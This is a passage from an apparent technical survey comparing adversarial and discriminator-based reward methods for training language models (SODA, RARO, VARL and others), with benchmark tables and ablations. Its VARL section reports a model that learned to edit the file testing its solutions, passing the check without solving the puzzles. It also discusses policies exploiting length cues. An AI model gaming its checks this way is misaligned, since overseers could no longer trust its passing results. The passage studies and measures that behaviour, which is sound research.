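Across four student models and four sets of prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases and scored 0.9 points higher on average. Training the 7B student took about 4 hours with SODA, compared with 40 with GAD on the same hardware, and used 27% less memory per graphics card. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, so small differences in setup could explain the gap in scores. Even if the two methods scored the same, SODA would be preferable because it trains faster.

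When Chen and colleagues replaced SODA's negatives with new student responses at step 200, the Qwen 3B score fell from 49.2 to 47.8. DPO always pushes the student away from its own response, even when that response is as good as the teacher's, which becomes more common as the student improves. A GAD discriminator can instead give equally good responses the same score. SODA therefore depends on a large gap between student and teacher. Chen and colleagues expect its pairs to become unreliable for students of around 72 billion parameters, but they did not test this.

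### RARO: one model as policy and critic

Many questions come with good answers but no record of the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning on such answers teaches a model to skip the reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO), which lets the policy write its own reasoning and trains it only on whether the final answer resembles an expert's.

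The discriminator is a language model that receives the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer. It reasons in writing, then names the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. Cai and colleagues call it a critic, although it judges answers and doesn't estimate returns. The rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
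| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A tie gives the critic a higher expected reward than a guess if its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. For poetry, the critic's reward for a tie is 0.5. If ties weren't allowed, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, such as two correct solutions to a math problem, and the policy's reward would randomly be 0 or 1. The policy's reward for a tie is always 0.6.

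In RARO, the same model acts as both policy and critic, and GRPO updates both roles in the same batch. Half of the critic's comparisons use the policy's newest answers, and the rest use answers from a buffer of all its past ones. The policy learns only from new answers. Each training step took 15% longer on one task and 32% longer on another than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, and RARO also needed more steps.

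Cai and colleagues tested three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to get 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied math problems. For the poetry task, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems and later judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and the percentage of comparisons won for poetry.

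| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

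RARO nearly matched the answer checker on Countdown but stayed about 9 points behind on DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it. Doubling the trained Countdown model's reasoning limit from its training value to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model gained nothing from longer limits. DPO did much worse than RARO on these tasks, so SODA's success with chat responses may not carry over to reasoning tasks. On Countdown, DPO also got worse when later rounds used new samples, falling from 40.4% to 32.2%, which agrees with SODA's result.

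The critic remains useful after training. Using it in a knockout tournament to choose among 16 answers from the 7B model to each DeepMath problem raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Removing one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath system gave these accuracies:

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | – |
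| No tie option | 38.6% | – |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No buffer of old answers | 35.4% | Oscillation after about 300 steps, then only ties |

The choice of test problems alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.9 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for the buffer and the critic's reasoning, but little for sharing one model. The collapse into ties leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce, because if every response earns 0.6, none is better than its group's average.

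Training with RARO was less stable on poetry than on math. The rewards of both roles oscillated, and so did the score on validation prompts, although the score trended upward overall. It is therefore worth saving checkpoints often when using RARO for creative writing.

### VARL: a correctness check times D

Sometimes an automatic check exists but captures only part of what people want. A program that passes its tests may still be an unreadable rewrite. *Right in the Right Way* introduces VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), which uses the reward

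(1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y)).

φ is a feature filter that reduces the output y to the properties worth imitating. For bug fixes, it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the code. For stories, another language model writes a short description of plot, style and tone, and the discriminator receives only that description. The discriminator trains on human examples and only those policy outputs that pass the check, so it doesn't use its capacity to recognize wrong answers.

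Multiplying the discriminator reward by the correctness check makes some common reward formulas unsuitable. The expected reward is the policy's pass rate times the average discriminator reward of its correct outputs. With the logit reward, a correct answer with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39 while a wrong answer would earn 0, so the policy would learn to fail the check. The GAIL reward avoids this problem, but it is 9.2 at D = 0.9999, so one unusually human-like answer would count as much as 13 answers with D = 0.5. Using D itself as the reward keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

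Because this reward multiplies correctness by D, it can favor a less accurate policy that writes more like a person. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average D of 0.2 earns 0.18, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average D of 0.5 earns 0.25. *Right in the Right Way* describes imitation as secondary to correctness under this reward, but that is true only in the sense that wrong answers earn nothing.

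In the bug-fixing experiment, a 7B model learned from 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, about the same as reinforcement learning on the tests alone achieved. But the model trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy.

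This last result seems to conflict with RARO, whose critic taught a model to solve math problems without any check. A likely reason is that VARL's discriminator outputs a probability directly, while RARO's critic reasons first and can compare an answer with the expert's answer to the same question. Without the reasoning, RARO did no better than fine-tuning. The tasks also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

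For stories, the "check" was whether a language model preferred the generated story to a human one. An 8B model trained with VARL won 22% of comparisons under a different, stronger judge, up from 2%. A model trained only on the first judge's preference won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones in features such as genre and pacing. Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories human-like but barely raised the win rate. Unlike the main evaluations of GAD and RARO, this one measures diversity as well as quality, as Caccia and colleagues had asked.

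In the third experiment, a 3B model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that tested its solutions. Reinforcement learning on the test alone soon produced a model that edited the file instead of solving the puzzles. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of outputs. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

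A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the fine-tuned model, didn't prevent cheating. Even with the strongest penalty, the policy cheated in more than 96% of outputs. A rough calculation shows that the penalty is too small to offset the reward for passing the check. If the fine-tuned model cheats 10% of the time, always cheating adds only log 10, or 2.3, to the KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 0.01, this reduces the reward by 0.023, while passing the check adds 1.

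VARL's low cheating rate is somewhat surprising because 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, and an ideal discriminator would penalize cheating only while the policy cheats more often than the demonstrations do. The policy may have learned to solve the puzzles and stopped trying anything else. If a larger share of the demonstrations contained cheating, the discriminator could be much less effective at preventing it.

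### Overfitting, forgetting and superficial cues

The three systems deal with the familiar problems of adversarial training in different ways:

| | GAD | RARO | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's input | Prompt and full response | Question and two final answers | Prompt and filtered features |
| Keeping the two sides balanced | Joint warmup, equal model sizes | Tie option, adjustable weights for the two roles | Discriminator warmup, no updates while its accuracy is 80% or higher |
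| Old samples in discriminator training | None | Half of the comparisons | Half of the policy samples |
| Protection against length and formatting cues | Continual updates, a length limit when choosing checkpoints | Reasoning hidden from the critic, overlong outputs excluded | Feature filter |

None of these methods uses the gradient penalties common in control tasks. Memorization may be less of a danger here because the datasets are much larger. VARL's discriminator trains for a single pass over tens of thousands of demonstrations, whereas the Walker's discriminator trains repeatedly on a few hundred pairs. GAD trains a discriminator of several billion parameters for three passes over its 200,000 teacher responses, so it would be worth comparing the discriminator's scores on training and held-out prompts.

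VARL's accuracy threshold matters partly because VARL, unlike GAD, doesn't divide reward differences by the group's standard deviation. When D is near zero for every response, those differences stay tiny. A threshold can also leave the discriminator too weak, as may have happened with the Klask policy. VARL's discriminator at least remained strong enough to keep bug fixes short and stories varied.

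The evidence favors keeping old samples to prevent forgetting, since RARO collapsed without them. VARL draws half of its policy samples from recent outputs and half from a random selection of everything the policy has produced. GAD stayed stable without old samples, perhaps because its student starts close to the teacher and changes little.

Length is the most persistent superficial cue. When VARL's discriminator received full stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's responses then swung between long and short, and its win rate during training was lower. A filter prevents this only if its designer knows which properties matter, and the policy can still change whatever the filter removes. For a new task, it makes sense to plot response length from the first training step and to test how well length alone separates demonstrations from policy outputs.

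### Rewards for single steps

A single reward for a long response gives little information about which part was good. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cuts mathematical reasoning into slices, ending each one where a new thought clearly begins or when it reaches 320 tokens. A discriminator labels each slice as sound or unsound, and the reasoning model's reward is the share of sound slices, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The discriminator earns reward for distinguishing reference slices from generated ones and for giving labels that agree with the correctness of the final answer.

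On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school math competition, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7B model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8B model. These gains are measured against the starting models, so they include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. The discriminator for the 7B model had 1.5 billion parameters, so a discriminator can be much smaller than the policy and still be useful.

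Averaging over slices can give one wrong answer a higher reward than another, but it doesn't assign credit to particular slices. It may also reward padding. A solution with 8 sound slices out of 10 earns 0.8, and adding 10 trivial but sound slices would raise this to 0.9.

Other methods learn finer-grained rewards. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for every token from expert solutions, without labels for individual steps. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares rewards for whole solutions, intervals and single tokens, and uses them to rank finished solutions and locate errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) does not use a discriminator. It shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning solves the same problem as IQ-Learn, so a reward for each token can be recovered from the fine-tuned model's probabilities. That reward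 stays fixed while the policy improves, which avoids oscillation but leaves the reward uncorrected if the policy learns to exploit it.

### A negative result and the limits of scale

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a failure with a similar kind of reward. The system predicts how a digital environment will respond to an agent's actions. In one version, a judge decided whether each prediction could have come from the real environment, and training barely converged, mainly because the judge produced too many false negatives. Another version, which used a binary preference between two outputs, converged slowly, partly because the preference was unstable when both outputs were plausible but worded differently. RARO's tie option addresses this instability. Asking whether an output looks real is evidently not enough by itself, although the result doesn't show that a discriminator trained along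 with the policy would also have failed.

All the successful experiments used fairly small models. The policies had 3 to 14 billion parameters with GAD, 1.5 to 7 billion with RARO, 3 to 8 billion with VARL, and 7 or 8 billion with slice rewards. RARO's accuracy on DeepMath and its poetry win rate both rose with model size, but on Countdown a 3B model did worse than a 1.5B one, whether trained with RARO or with an answer checker. A larger policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its discriminator has to find subtler differences, and any remaining difference in length or formatting becomes relatively easier to exploit. It is therefore unclear whether discriminator rewards still help at the size of the leading models.
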